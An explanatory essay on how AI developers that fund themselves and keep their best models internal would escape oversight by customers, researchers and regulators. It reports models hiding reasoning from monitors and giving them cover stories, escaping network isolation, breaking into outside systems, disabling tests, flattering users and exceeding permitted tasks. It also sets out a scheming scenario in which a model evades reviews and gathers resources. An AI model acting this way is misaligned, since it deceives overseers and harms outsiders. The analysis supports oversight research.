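# What happens to oversight if AI developers no longer need customers

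## What selling AI models makes visible, and what it would mean to stop needing buyers

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Two of these companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), earn most of their income by selling access to their models. Individuals subscribe to a chat assistant, and businesses connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the amount of text processed. Training and running the models takes so much computing power that both companies have also raised large sums from investors.

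Selling a model exposes it to people the developer does not control. Customers find its faults, academics test it, rival companies evaluate it, and journalists and officials hear from all of them. This oversight is an unplanned side effect of selling, and it would shrink if a developer could fund its own work and chose to keep its best models to itself.

To deploy a model is to put it to real work, as distinct from training or testing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". A company whose newest model writes code for its own engineers, and for nobody else, has deployed it internally. External deployment, or release, is anything wider than that, from a public launch down to access for a few chosen customers.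 (Statutes define deployment in their own ways, and some of them may reach internal use.)

In bank regulation, market discipline is the pressure that depositors and lenders put on a bank that takes too much risk. Depositors can move their money and lenders can charge more, and supervisors rely partly on that pressure to limit risk. It fails if depositors don't know about the risks, which is why the Basel II accord of 2004 called on banks to publish details of them. For an AI developer, market discipline comes from customers who can leave and investors who can withhold money. It works only if they know what the company is doing and the company needs their business or money.

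A self-financing developer could pay for computing power and staff without selling access to its models or raising new money from outside. A laboratory that has no customers but depends on investors for next year's budget is not self-financing. Keeping a model inside the company is a separate matter, because it prevents outsiders from learning about the model but does not change the company's need for money.

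### Who learns what between training and sale

A developer's employees use a new model before anyone outside the company does. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and opened it to outsiders only in early 2024. Staff may also work with versions that the public never gets, such as "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues suspect that developers discover much of what a model can do, both useful and harmful, by using it at work. They acknowledge that this is partly speculation, because companies publish little about internal use.

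If the developer invites them, outside testers examine the model next. They include red-teamers, who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Testers typically get a near-finished model for a limited time, and the developer has a large say in what they may publish. At launch, the developer usually releases a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. Much of this work happens because a launch is coming. Stix and colleagues note that externally deployed systems are more likely to go through several rounds of testing. Outsiders cannot tell whether purely internal systems get the same testing.

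Once the model goes on sale, customers put it to uses that no tester thought of and learn where it fails in their own work, such as drafting contracts or repairing twenty-year-old software. They can run the same job on a competitor's model and switch if it does better. The developer also learns from their complaints and usage records.

Independent researchers can buy the same access and publish what they find without the developer's approval, so long as the terms of service allow it. How much they can examine depends on how the model is released. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the full weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) eleven days later, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can examine the inside of Kimi K3,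 while buyers of OpenAI's proprietary models see only inputs and outputs.

Rivals use a released model too, and they have more reason than most to look for its weaknesses. They find out how far ahead or behind they are, and they may train their own models on its output. This practice is called distillation, and a 2026 industry letter signed by OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta describes it as "a widely used technique". Investors learn whether people will pay for the model, whether they stay, and what it costs to serve them, so they can check a founder's account of how good the technology is. Regulators receive the filings the law requires, some of them due only on release, and learn a good deal more second-hand from complaints, published tests and the press.

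If the company never released the model, only its employees and perhaps a few invited testers would know it firsthand. Everyone else would depend on what those people chose or were obliged to tell them.

### The premise, and how far it holds today

No company is known to cover its own costs while permanently keeping its strongest models for internal use. *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed a $110 billion funding round in March 2026. Altman, its chief executive, said in September that the company felt no pressure to go public this year, but a company that has just raised that much is hardly independent of investors. Anthropic, however much of its costs revenue now covers, has also turned to investors, through a share offering this autumn that Eisenstadt and Metz call record-breaking in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped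 solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

A developer might stop needing outside customers for its models by using its best model to build its own products or run its own businesses. It might also use the model for AI research, so that each successor arrives sooner and costs less, or fund itself for a time from its cash reserves.

Reserves run out, and faster research does not by itself pay for electricity and chips, so in the long run the income would probably have to come from products. A developer that relied on products would still have buyers, but they would buy things like accounting software or drug candidates and encounter the model only through those. Using the model for research could also weaken the incentive to sell it. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of human AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and argue that licence income could soon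 look small beside the gain. Such a company would also have a motive to stop competitors from buying the model that put it ahead.

### Why a developer might keep its best model, and what stands in the way

In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in Big Technology in late July 2026, technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz made the commercial case for not selling the newest model. He argues that a developer's best strategy depends on the size of its lead. If one or two companies are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several are level, competition drives down the price of access, and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products on top of the models. He places OpenAI and Anthropic in between, with a narrow lead. Their best move, he argues, may be to "pull up the ladder" by keeping the newest model and using it to build software that competitors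 on older models cannot match. Every software firm could build with that model if it were on sale, so withholding it gives the developer an advantage for as long as its lead lasts.

Developers may not be able to withhold their models for long. Kantrowitz himself counts five, six or seven companies that may share the lead, partly because of open-weight models from China. If one developer stops selling, its API customers will move to the closest rival that still sells. Even if all of them stopped for a time, any one could start selling again and take the whole market. Kantrowitz also concedes that withholding models would "likely demolish" API revenue, which is a serious problem for companies trying to attract stock market investors.

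A long lead seems a less safe case for selling than he suggests. A developer well ahead of the field could keep this year's model for itself and sell last year's at a high price, since last year's would still beat everything else on offer. It would give up much less revenue than a company in a close race that withheld its newest model.

Altman has disavowed the idea. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in the week of Kantrowitz's essay, and he called concentrated power over AI terrifying. In October he told Politico that the technology "has to be democratized", according to Common Dreams' *Freaking Insane* (2026). In November he told a podcaster that he did not think "only us having it is good either", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*. His consistency is some evidence that he means it, but these are one executive's stated preferences and aren't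 binding on anyone. They also leave unclear whether everyone would get the strongest model or a product built with it.

Later that month the same possibility came up for a different reason. For *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. These sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell, and that people in both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. Some want to stop training new models altogether. Both proposals are motivated by safety concerns. Training by trial and error rewards models for getting round restrictions when cheating raises the score, and the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a cover story.

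Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has formally decided to stop releasing models, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a Hong Kong account of the Axios story. It also reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the proposal more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

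The Axios account also doesn't suggest that either company has stopped needing customers. Some of the employees fear that executives will choose profit over safety, which makes sense only if releasing the models is the profitable choice. So the report is good evidence that withholding models is a real option, but no evidence that financial independence is the reason for doing it. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare the hidden models with the public ones. Money still matters, because a company that did not need the sales could withhold a model at much lower cost, whatever its reason.

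Business Today's *Stop training new models* also describes a compromise under discussion, in which the companies would offer limited access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing the models' full capabilities. Kantrowitz arrived at nearly the same arrangement by considering only the profit motive. A customer using such an application could not tell which motive had led the company to limit access.

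### Where today's companies stand

A developer may or may not need customers, and may or may not release its models, which gives four possible positions. The placements below are a judgement as of November 2026.

| | Offers its strongest model to outsiders | Keeps its strongest model inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs income from customers of its models** | Moonshot AI, with Kimi K3 | OpenAI and Anthropic at present, on the account in Mills |
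| **Does not need that income** | Google and Meta, as far as outsiders can tell | Safe Superintelligence, which lives on investors' money; no self-financing developer so far |

The columns describe a developer's situation at a given time more than a type of company. Every developer is in the right column for a while after training a new model, as OpenAI was during the six months it kept GPT-4 internal, and moves to the left column at launch. The Axios sources describe the possibility of staying in the right column. Moonshot's place in the top row assumes that it still needs to earn money despite backing from the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

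Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising revenue, and Big Technology calls their efforts "profit-insensitive". They come closest to the self-financing developer in the definition, yet they still offer models to the public, so being able to do without customers evidently does not lead directly to secrecy. But these companies have search engines and social networks to improve and rivals to keep in check, and a laboratory that has only a model might choose differently.

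Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is such a laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with a single declared product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system that surpasses people at most kinds of intellectual work. Nvidia, the chip maker, took a substantial stake in July 2026, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports SSI's claim that the money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts its total reported funding at $8 billion. SSI has no customers to lose, but it depends entirely on investors, who could refuse it money. Its place in the table may change, since Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a product might be near.

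SSI is an extreme case, but it is fairly common for new AI laboratories to raise money without having released a commercial product. Singh, drawing on The Economist, counts 29 new research laboratories that raised a total of $23 billion over two years, and fewer than 35 per cent of them had released anything commercial. Investors appear willing to fund a good deal of AI research that no customer has tried.

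### Selling an older model while keeping the best one

A company in the top right of the table still has subscribers, API customers, published test results and quarterly revenue, but all of that information is about the older model it sells. Customers learn that model's faults and researchers measure it, so rivals who rely on those measurements underestimate how far ahead the company is. Investors can see that sales are healthy without knowing what the staff now use instead of the product. The model used internally matters most, and only employees and any testers they let in know it.

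The loss matters more because the older model may not be representative of the newer one. The Axios sources describe concealed reasoning and cover stories that are worst in the most advanced internal systems, so a clean record for the public model is weak evidence about its successor.

Two episodes in mathematics show what outsiders can still find out. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had made progress on a problem close to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of those zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, and the new proof raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. Two outside experts examined the work, and Anthropic published a computer-checkable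 version. In November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, claimed a proof of the hypothesis itself, again with an unreleased Claude. Eisenstadt and Metz report that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked it on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks.

Outsiders could test these results because a reader can check a formal proof without access to whatever produced it. Few of the things a company does with an internal model can be checked this way. The proofs don't show how often the model fails, what it does when an instruction gets in its way, or what other work Anthropic gives it. The company, or in November one employee, also chose when the public heard about them.

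Outsiders sometimes learn about a model through a safety incident. Mills attributes several of the industry's most serious incidents to unreleased models, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Customers had not had a chance to try those models.

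## The case that losing customers removes a real check on developers

If a developer released nothing, outsiders would learn of its models' faults only from insiders or, as with Hugging Face, from an accident. How much that matters depends on what customers and other outsiders contribute today. On the most worried view they contribute a good deal, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. Releasing a model exposes it to people the developer does not control.
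2. Some of those people find faults that the developer missed, or knew about and left alone.
3. The developer has to deal with those faults, because it needs these people's money.
4. A self-financing developer that keeps its strongest model inside loses the exposure, and it no longer needs anyone's money enough to have to respond.

If all four are true, a check on the company's conduct disappears, and nothing takes its place unless somebody builds a replacement.

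Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since release means giving access to someone outside the company. Premise 2 is empirical and depends on which faults people can see in a model they can only reach through a chat window or an API. Premise 3 combines two empirical claims, that developers fix what outsiders complain about and that they do so for the money. If their lawyers, staff or consciences would have made them fix the fault anyway, losing customers does little to weaken the check. Premise 4 follows mostly from the definitions, but it also assumes that a company free to keep its model internal would do so, and Google and Meta have released theirs.

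The argument requires only that a company with customers fixes more faults, or fixes them sooner, than it would without customers. Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer lose both its users and its need for money, so the support for this view comes from research on internal deployment and from theories about other institutions.

### Why the best models might never come out

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues predicted that more and more AI systems, especially the most capable, would run only inside the companies that made them, possibly for as long as they were in use. One reason they give is the gain from automating research. Another is that the market favors the leader. By an estimate they cite, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run, so the leader can serve almost everyone at little extra cost while the runner-up struggles. They expect the race to artificial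 general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than people, to favor the leader even more. A company in that race might release nothing until it had a model sure to win. Keeping its progress secret could also slow its rivals, who would no longer know what they had to beat.

The cost figures also support the opposite conclusion. A model that is expensive to train and cheap to run earns most when as many people as possible pay to use it, so its developer has a reason to sell access. Withholding the model makes sense only if faster research is worth more than the lost sales. A year and a half after the prediction, OpenAI and Anthropic still sell models, although some of their employees now want to reserve the next models for internal use.

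### Fewer safeguards, more permissions

Safeguards often make a model less useful, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses some harmless ones. Stix and colleagues therefore expect pressure to loosen safeguards for staff. They also think a developer has less incentive to make an internal model safe and reliable, because much of the reward for that work is a better reputation and a product more useful to customers. This second argument is the closest they come to premise 3.

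An internal model may also be able to do more, because helping with research requires it to read and change the company's code and run experiments on the company's computers. Without deliberate limits, it might be able to alter its own training or its successor's, or the software that monitors either of them. Engineers normally review AI-written code before it goes into use, but a model could write code faster than they can read it.

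An employee might also be able to edit a model's system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every request, and tell the model to serve the employee's own interests. Stix and colleagues mention reports, apparently confirmed by an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, that the system prompt of its Grok 3 chatbot once contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok 3 was a public product, but if it had been an internal model, only other employees could have noticed the instruction.

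All this is reasoning from incentives. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about what internal models have permission to do.

### Two dangers inside the company

Stix and colleagues see two dangers in this. The first is loss of control through automated AI research, in which a company uses its best model to build a better one, uses that one to build the next, and so on. Each round leaves people less time to test the new model.

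They roughly calculate how much faster a developer could progress. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same performance to a third each year, so efficiency grows by a factor of 3. If an internal model raised that yearly factor to 9, the company would make a year's worth of ordinary progress in t years, where 9^t = 3. This gives t = 0.5, or six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Tripling the rate would require a yearly factor of 3³ = 27 and would shorten the time to four months. In either case, the size of the boost is an assumption.

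The danger grows if one of these models is scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In the paper's example, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, and the developers give it more computing power and more freedom. When ethics reviews and legal checks slow the model down, it works around one of them, the research speeds up, and training rewards the behaviour. Eventually the model treats gaining resources and avoiding oversight as goals in themselves, and it has copies throughout the company by the time anyone finds out.

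Any step in that story might not happen. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen only clumsy scheming, in controlled experiments. Anonymous accounts this November described internal models that hide their reasoning, which is closer to the story but still far from a model taking over its developer. Customers also might not catch a scheming model, since it could behave well for them too. But released models do show customers and other outsiders how capable the technology has become. If the best models stayed inside, governments would lose that warning just as progress sped up.

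The second danger, an unnoticed build-up of power, could arise even if the model follows instructions. If most of the acceleration came from better software, outsiders would not see a burst of new data centres that might alert them. A few executives with sole access to the model might acquire capabilities associated with states, such as intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons. A coup ordinarily needs many people, any of whom may refuse to take part or reveal the plan, but AI could do much of their work.

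The secrecy seems easier to maintain while the company gathers these abilities than once it uses them. Stix and colleagues also imagine the company outcompeting human-run firms in virtually any sector it enters, and those firms would surely notice. Still, selling the model would reduce this danger even if buyers found no faults in it, because they would get some of the same abilities as the company. The four premises don't include this benefit.

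### Released and internal models compared

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare the two kinds of deployment point by point. Their comparison, shortened:

| | Released model | Model used only inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards** | Refusal training, content filters, usage limits | Often fewer; some versions comply with any request |
| **Access** | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface | Staff may change its instructions and connect it to other AI systems |
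| **Work** | Serves customers, with little access to company data or infrastructure | Can analyse detailed user data, run experiments and help design the next model |
| **Changes** | Customers want stable versions | Continuous retraining and branching, with no natural point for a test |
| **Outside information** | Users, researchers, journalists and rivals | Whatever the company discloses |
| **Accountability** | Companies often respond when problems become public | None from outside |

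Some of these differences are reasonable, so fewer safeguards do not prove carelessness. A public chatbot has to handle anonymous strangers, while a company knows who its employees are and can accept some risks with them that it would not accept with the public.

Customers also create occasions for testing, even when they find no faults themselves. A business that has built its software on a model doesn't want the model's behavior to keep changing, so the developer issues numbered versions, and each new version is an occasion for testing. Staff can keep adjusting an internal model for months, or split it into several variants, without any such occasion.

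The accountability row includes premise 3, that companies respond when problems become visible. Kwon and Casper state this as a general observation, without giving examples or saying how often it happens. "None from outside" is also too strong, because some of the laws they examine cover internal use.

Their most important claim is that internal deployment is "upstream" of external deployment. A company that uses its best model for research is deciding in private what the public will get later and how soon. They quote executives to show that this is already happening. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Altman set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028, and OpenAI announced this September that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.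 These are companies' accounts of their own work, but they are what one would expect given the incentives.

An AI company's internal decisions shape its next model no matter how many customers it has. Anthropic's subscribers, for example, can reject a new Claude when it comes out, but by then Anthropic may have used an internal model for months, and that model may have passed its faults on to the new Claude. A company that doesn't need customers may never release its new model at all.

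### Leaving, complaining and the need to listen

Both studies mainly explain what outsiders stop seeing when a company keeps a model internal. They explain much less about why a company would listen to outsiders at all. For that, the argument relies on an older idea from economics.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined what people do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit hurts the organisation, but managers who lose a tenth of their subscribers still have to guess what is wrong. A complaint explains the problem, but managers can ignore it. They have more reason to pay attention if the person complaining might take their money elsewhere.

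The model, applied to governments, predicts that rulers will avoid policies their citizens object to if the citizens can credibly threaten to leave and the rulers depend on them. Premise 3 is the same claim about developers and customers. Customers of a self-financing developer could still cancel their subscriptions, but the developer would lose nothing it needed.

Hirschman gives the example of a publicly funded school that declines, after which the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school can see that pupils are leaving, but it has no financial reason to improve, and the parents who could have explained what was wrong have gone. A self-financing developer with a public product would be in much the same position. If it also withdrew the product, it would receive few informed complaints, because people who have never used a model can't describe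 its faults.

The school is also a warning against relying too much on competition. Suppose a security engineer notices that a coding model switches off tests to make its work pass. If she moves to a rival's model without telling anyone, the developer loses a customer and learns nothing about the fault.

### From oil states to AI companies

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that draws much of its income from foreigners who pay for a resource such as oil, rather than from its own citizens. Hazem El Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani made the idea well known through their work on the oil states of the Persian Gulf. A government that depends on taxes gains when its people are productive and cannot safely ignore them altogether, while one that depends on oil has much less reason to educate or listen to them.

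In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this idea to AI. They argue that once AI can replace most human labour, states and companies will earn their money from AI instead of people, and will lose the incentive to employ, educate or look after people. They are concerned more with livelihoods and political power than with faults in models. The AI companies they describe also still have customers, and grow rich by selling AI to firms and governments that use it to replace workers. To apply their argument to oversight, one has to treat the developer as the oil state and its customers as the taxpayers.

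That substitution works well in one respect. Oil states also have customers, but a refinery can test the crude it buys without learning anything about how the government treats its critics. People who bought software or drugs made with a hidden model would be in the same position.

In other respects, a company is unlike an oil state. It has to obey laws it does not make, so a government can inspect or fine a developer whether or not anyone buys from it. This could change if developers built up power in the way Stix and colleagues fear. Customers also never had votes over a company, as taxpayers in a democracy have over their government. Developers also need skilled researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, so employees would keep some power to leave or complain until AI could do their jobs. Drago and Laine point out that AI, unlike oil, does not run out. That may be true for the economy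 as a whole, but a single company's lead can disappear as soon as a rival catches up.

The evidence about oil states is also mixed. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s, and each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money spend it on their people when they fear a revolt. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and the oil money did not damage either. In a 1999 book on the Arab monarchies, Michael Herb credited their survival to the relatives whom the rulers placed in government posts, not to oil. A commenter discussing *The Intelligence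 Curse* on the web forum LessWrong rejected the standard story of the resource curse outright.

A government that doesn't need taxes may still treat its people well if it fears them or if it had strong institutions before it had other income. If the same is true of AI developers, a good deal depends on which rules and habits of disclosure they have before they stop needing customers. A company that already lets outsiders examine its internal models would have to withdraw that access publicly, while one that never allowed it could carry on as before.

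### The company as its own customer

A sceptic might agree that outsiders would see less but argue that a self-financing developer would have just as much reason to fix faults. Such a company relies on its model more heavily than any subscriber. If the model writes its code and runs its experiments, a fault wastes the company's own money and may damage its next model. Its engineers are demanding users, and they can inspect the weights and full logs, which subscribers never see. OpenAI's pause this autumn seems to support the sceptic. Without waiting for customers to complain, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal research model broke through its network isolation.

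This is the most serious objection, because it gives developers a reason to fix faults even without customers' money at stake. The reply is that a company's self-interest covers only the faults that harm the company. A bug that slows research will get attention, but a model that evades a rule and finishes the job early may look excellent to the people who wanted the job done. The trouble begins this way in Stix and colleagues' scheming story. When a model harms outsiders, as in a break-in at another firm, they bear much of the loss unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay. And while a customer can leave without persuading anyone, an engineer who finds such a fault has to persuade managers who may have good commercial reasons to press on.

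OpenAI's pause also can't show what a developer without customers or investors would have done, because the company had both to reassure at the time. But customers may be no better a check than employees, since a model that cheats successfully may satisfy a subscriber as easily as an employee.

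## The case that customers were a weak or harmful check

Critics of the market as a safeguard think customers protect themselves and hardly anyone else. If a subscriber's AI agent finishes a job by breaking into another company's server, she may be satisfied with the work and never find out about the break-in, so the developer would not learn of the damage from her. The critics think this is the normal case. They also think needing customers' money gives a developer reasons to be less careful. If they are right, a developer that finances itself might be an improvement.

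### Harm to people who never bought the model

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. An invented example shows how large one can get without giving any customer a reason to stop buying. Suppose a million customers use a model for a year. Each gains $100 after paying for it and bears $1 of expected harm, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. People who never use the model together bear $1 billion of expected harm, for example from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

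Each customer compares $100 with $1 and keeps buying. Together the customers gain $100 million. Total harm comes to $1 billion plus the customers' own $1 million, about ten times the benefit. (This leaves out the developer's profit, which would have to exceed $901 per customer to tip the balance.)

Customers might keep buying even if they care about outsiders. Each customer's share of the harm to outsiders is $1,000. A customer who cared about a stranger's dollar a tenth as much as her own would count that as $100 and stop buying, but only if she knew the figure and her leaving would reduce the harm. If the danger comes from what the company does with the model in its own research, cancelling one subscription would not reduce it.

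Nobody knows the real figures for any AI model, and the example shows only that a product can sell well while doing enormous net harm. Still, some recent incidents also affected people other than the developer's customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping a cybersecurity test, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, mentions an experimental OpenAI model that got into an Australian health database. A ChatGPT subscriber who cancelled over either incident would have been protesting on someone else's behalf.

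Customers may also want the harmful feature. Some users enjoy flattery, and a GPT-4o update flattered users until OpenAI withdrew it in 2025. Criminals want models that are good at hacking.

Most of this seems right about paying customers. It is less convincing about release as a whole, because researchers and journalists get access to a model at the same time as customers, and many of them look specifically for harm to others. The same fault can also harm both customers and outsiders. An agent that ignores the limits of its task might delete a customer's files and later probe a stranger's server, so complaints about the files could give early warning about the server. Customers do least to protect outsiders when a model harms other people while doing exactly what its user wanted.

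### Revenue, rivals and a rewritten promise

A developer that depends on sales loses money every week it holds back a finished model, and its customers may move to a rival that launched first. Critics infer that the need for revenue shortens testing and weakens promises that were easy to keep when the company made them.

Anthropic's promise to pause is the obvious example. In September 2023 the company published a voluntary policy that set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment. The old policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers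 would do the same", and Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound alone. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy makes delay depend on what rivals are doing. It covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It is no longer bound by this promise once it stops believing it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic has therefore not promised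 to wait if it is in a close race with even one careless rival. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4 still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The rewrite loosened Anthropic's promise to stop, but it also added reporting duties. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and these reports must cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that it poses significant risks beyond those of the public models.

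It is harder to say how much customers had to do with the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests had turned out too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any one company. (A RAND report had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".) Sales were not among these reasons. The closest the policy comes to the subject is Anthropic's concession that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but Anthropic does not say that this conflict caused the rewrite.

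The documents support a claim about competition more firmly than one about customers. OpenAI's 2025 framework does too. The Decoder reported that the framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. But a company might prefer not to give money as a reason, and Anthropic pays for its place at the frontier largely with customers' money, so it can't easily separate keeping up with rivals from keeping its customers.

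The evidence on testing fits awkwardly with the critics' claim that commercial pressure weakens safety. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked developers about the timing of outside safety tests, one answered that it had finished them only after broad internal deployment. No customer was waiting at that stage, so sales can hardly explain why staff got the model before the tests were finished. Twelve former OpenAI employees did blame financial motives, arguing in a 2025 court brief that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. They knew the company well, but their brief offered a prediction, not evidence that a test had been cut short.

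Even if the critics are right about revenue and the two leading developers both stop needing customers, each may still want to reach superintelligence first, whether for prestige or because it doesn't trust the other with it. Governments might also press them to hurry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that states have a growing interest in the most powerful systems, for national security and competitiveness. The company also described its autumn pause in training as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI was already worried about falling behind while the models were still in training and not yet for sale.

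Secrecy could make this rivalry worse. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads applies only if there is "clear evidence" that nobody else is close. Much of that evidence now comes from rivals' released models. If every developer kept its best model internal, Anthropic could seldom be confident of its lead, so the promise would seldom apply.

### A laboratory built to be patient

A developer with no launch date has more time to investigate. It can give a researcher three more months to understand an odd result without losing a quarter's sales, and it loses less money if it abandons an unsafe design that no product depends on.

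The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) made roughly this case in June 2024. In their founding statement, they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model that keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

SSI has disclosed very little since. In its first two years it published no research, and for most of that time its website held only a short mission statement and a recruitment page, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the company. Investors still put $2 billion into SSI in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had no revenue. Nvidia then invested several billion more, as estimated by a source cited in The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Sutskever revealed only one thing about the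 work, that it concerned overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions.

Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after getting rare access to its secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). A large enough investor could therefore see work that the laboratory kept from the public. Presumably Nvidia wanted to know whether the research would work, which is a different question from whether it was safe.

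SSI may not be as insulated as its founders hoped. When they announced the company, Hetzner (2024) observed in Fortune that they hadn't explained how they would cover its costs and earn a return for their investors. Two years later, Globes reported an estimate that some of those investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said publicly that a first model would come out in August 2026. It doesn't seem to have come out by late November. SSI may have resisted the pressure, the model may not have been ready, or Baker may have been wrong about the date.

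The main weakness of the argument that a laboratory without customers can be more patient is that outsiders cannot tell whether it is being patient. A laboratory that has stopped to investigate a worrying result looks the same from outside as one that is racing ahead in private. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had no customers when its founders said they planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Their statement is fairly good evidence that the urge to go fast doesn't come only from sales.

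Checking this would require access inside the company, and even developers that invite outsiders in limit that access. OpenAI announced in November that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangement over time. For now, an assessor might confirm that a test took place but would struggle to learn whether a manager had refused an engineer another month of testing.

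### The launch that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI does not always put revenue first. It had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, to handle complex work with less human help, but it called off the launch on 28 September. According to Rai, internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It did not always report accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.

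The fault may have been a side effect of an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, except when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. Jain said the balance was hard to find.

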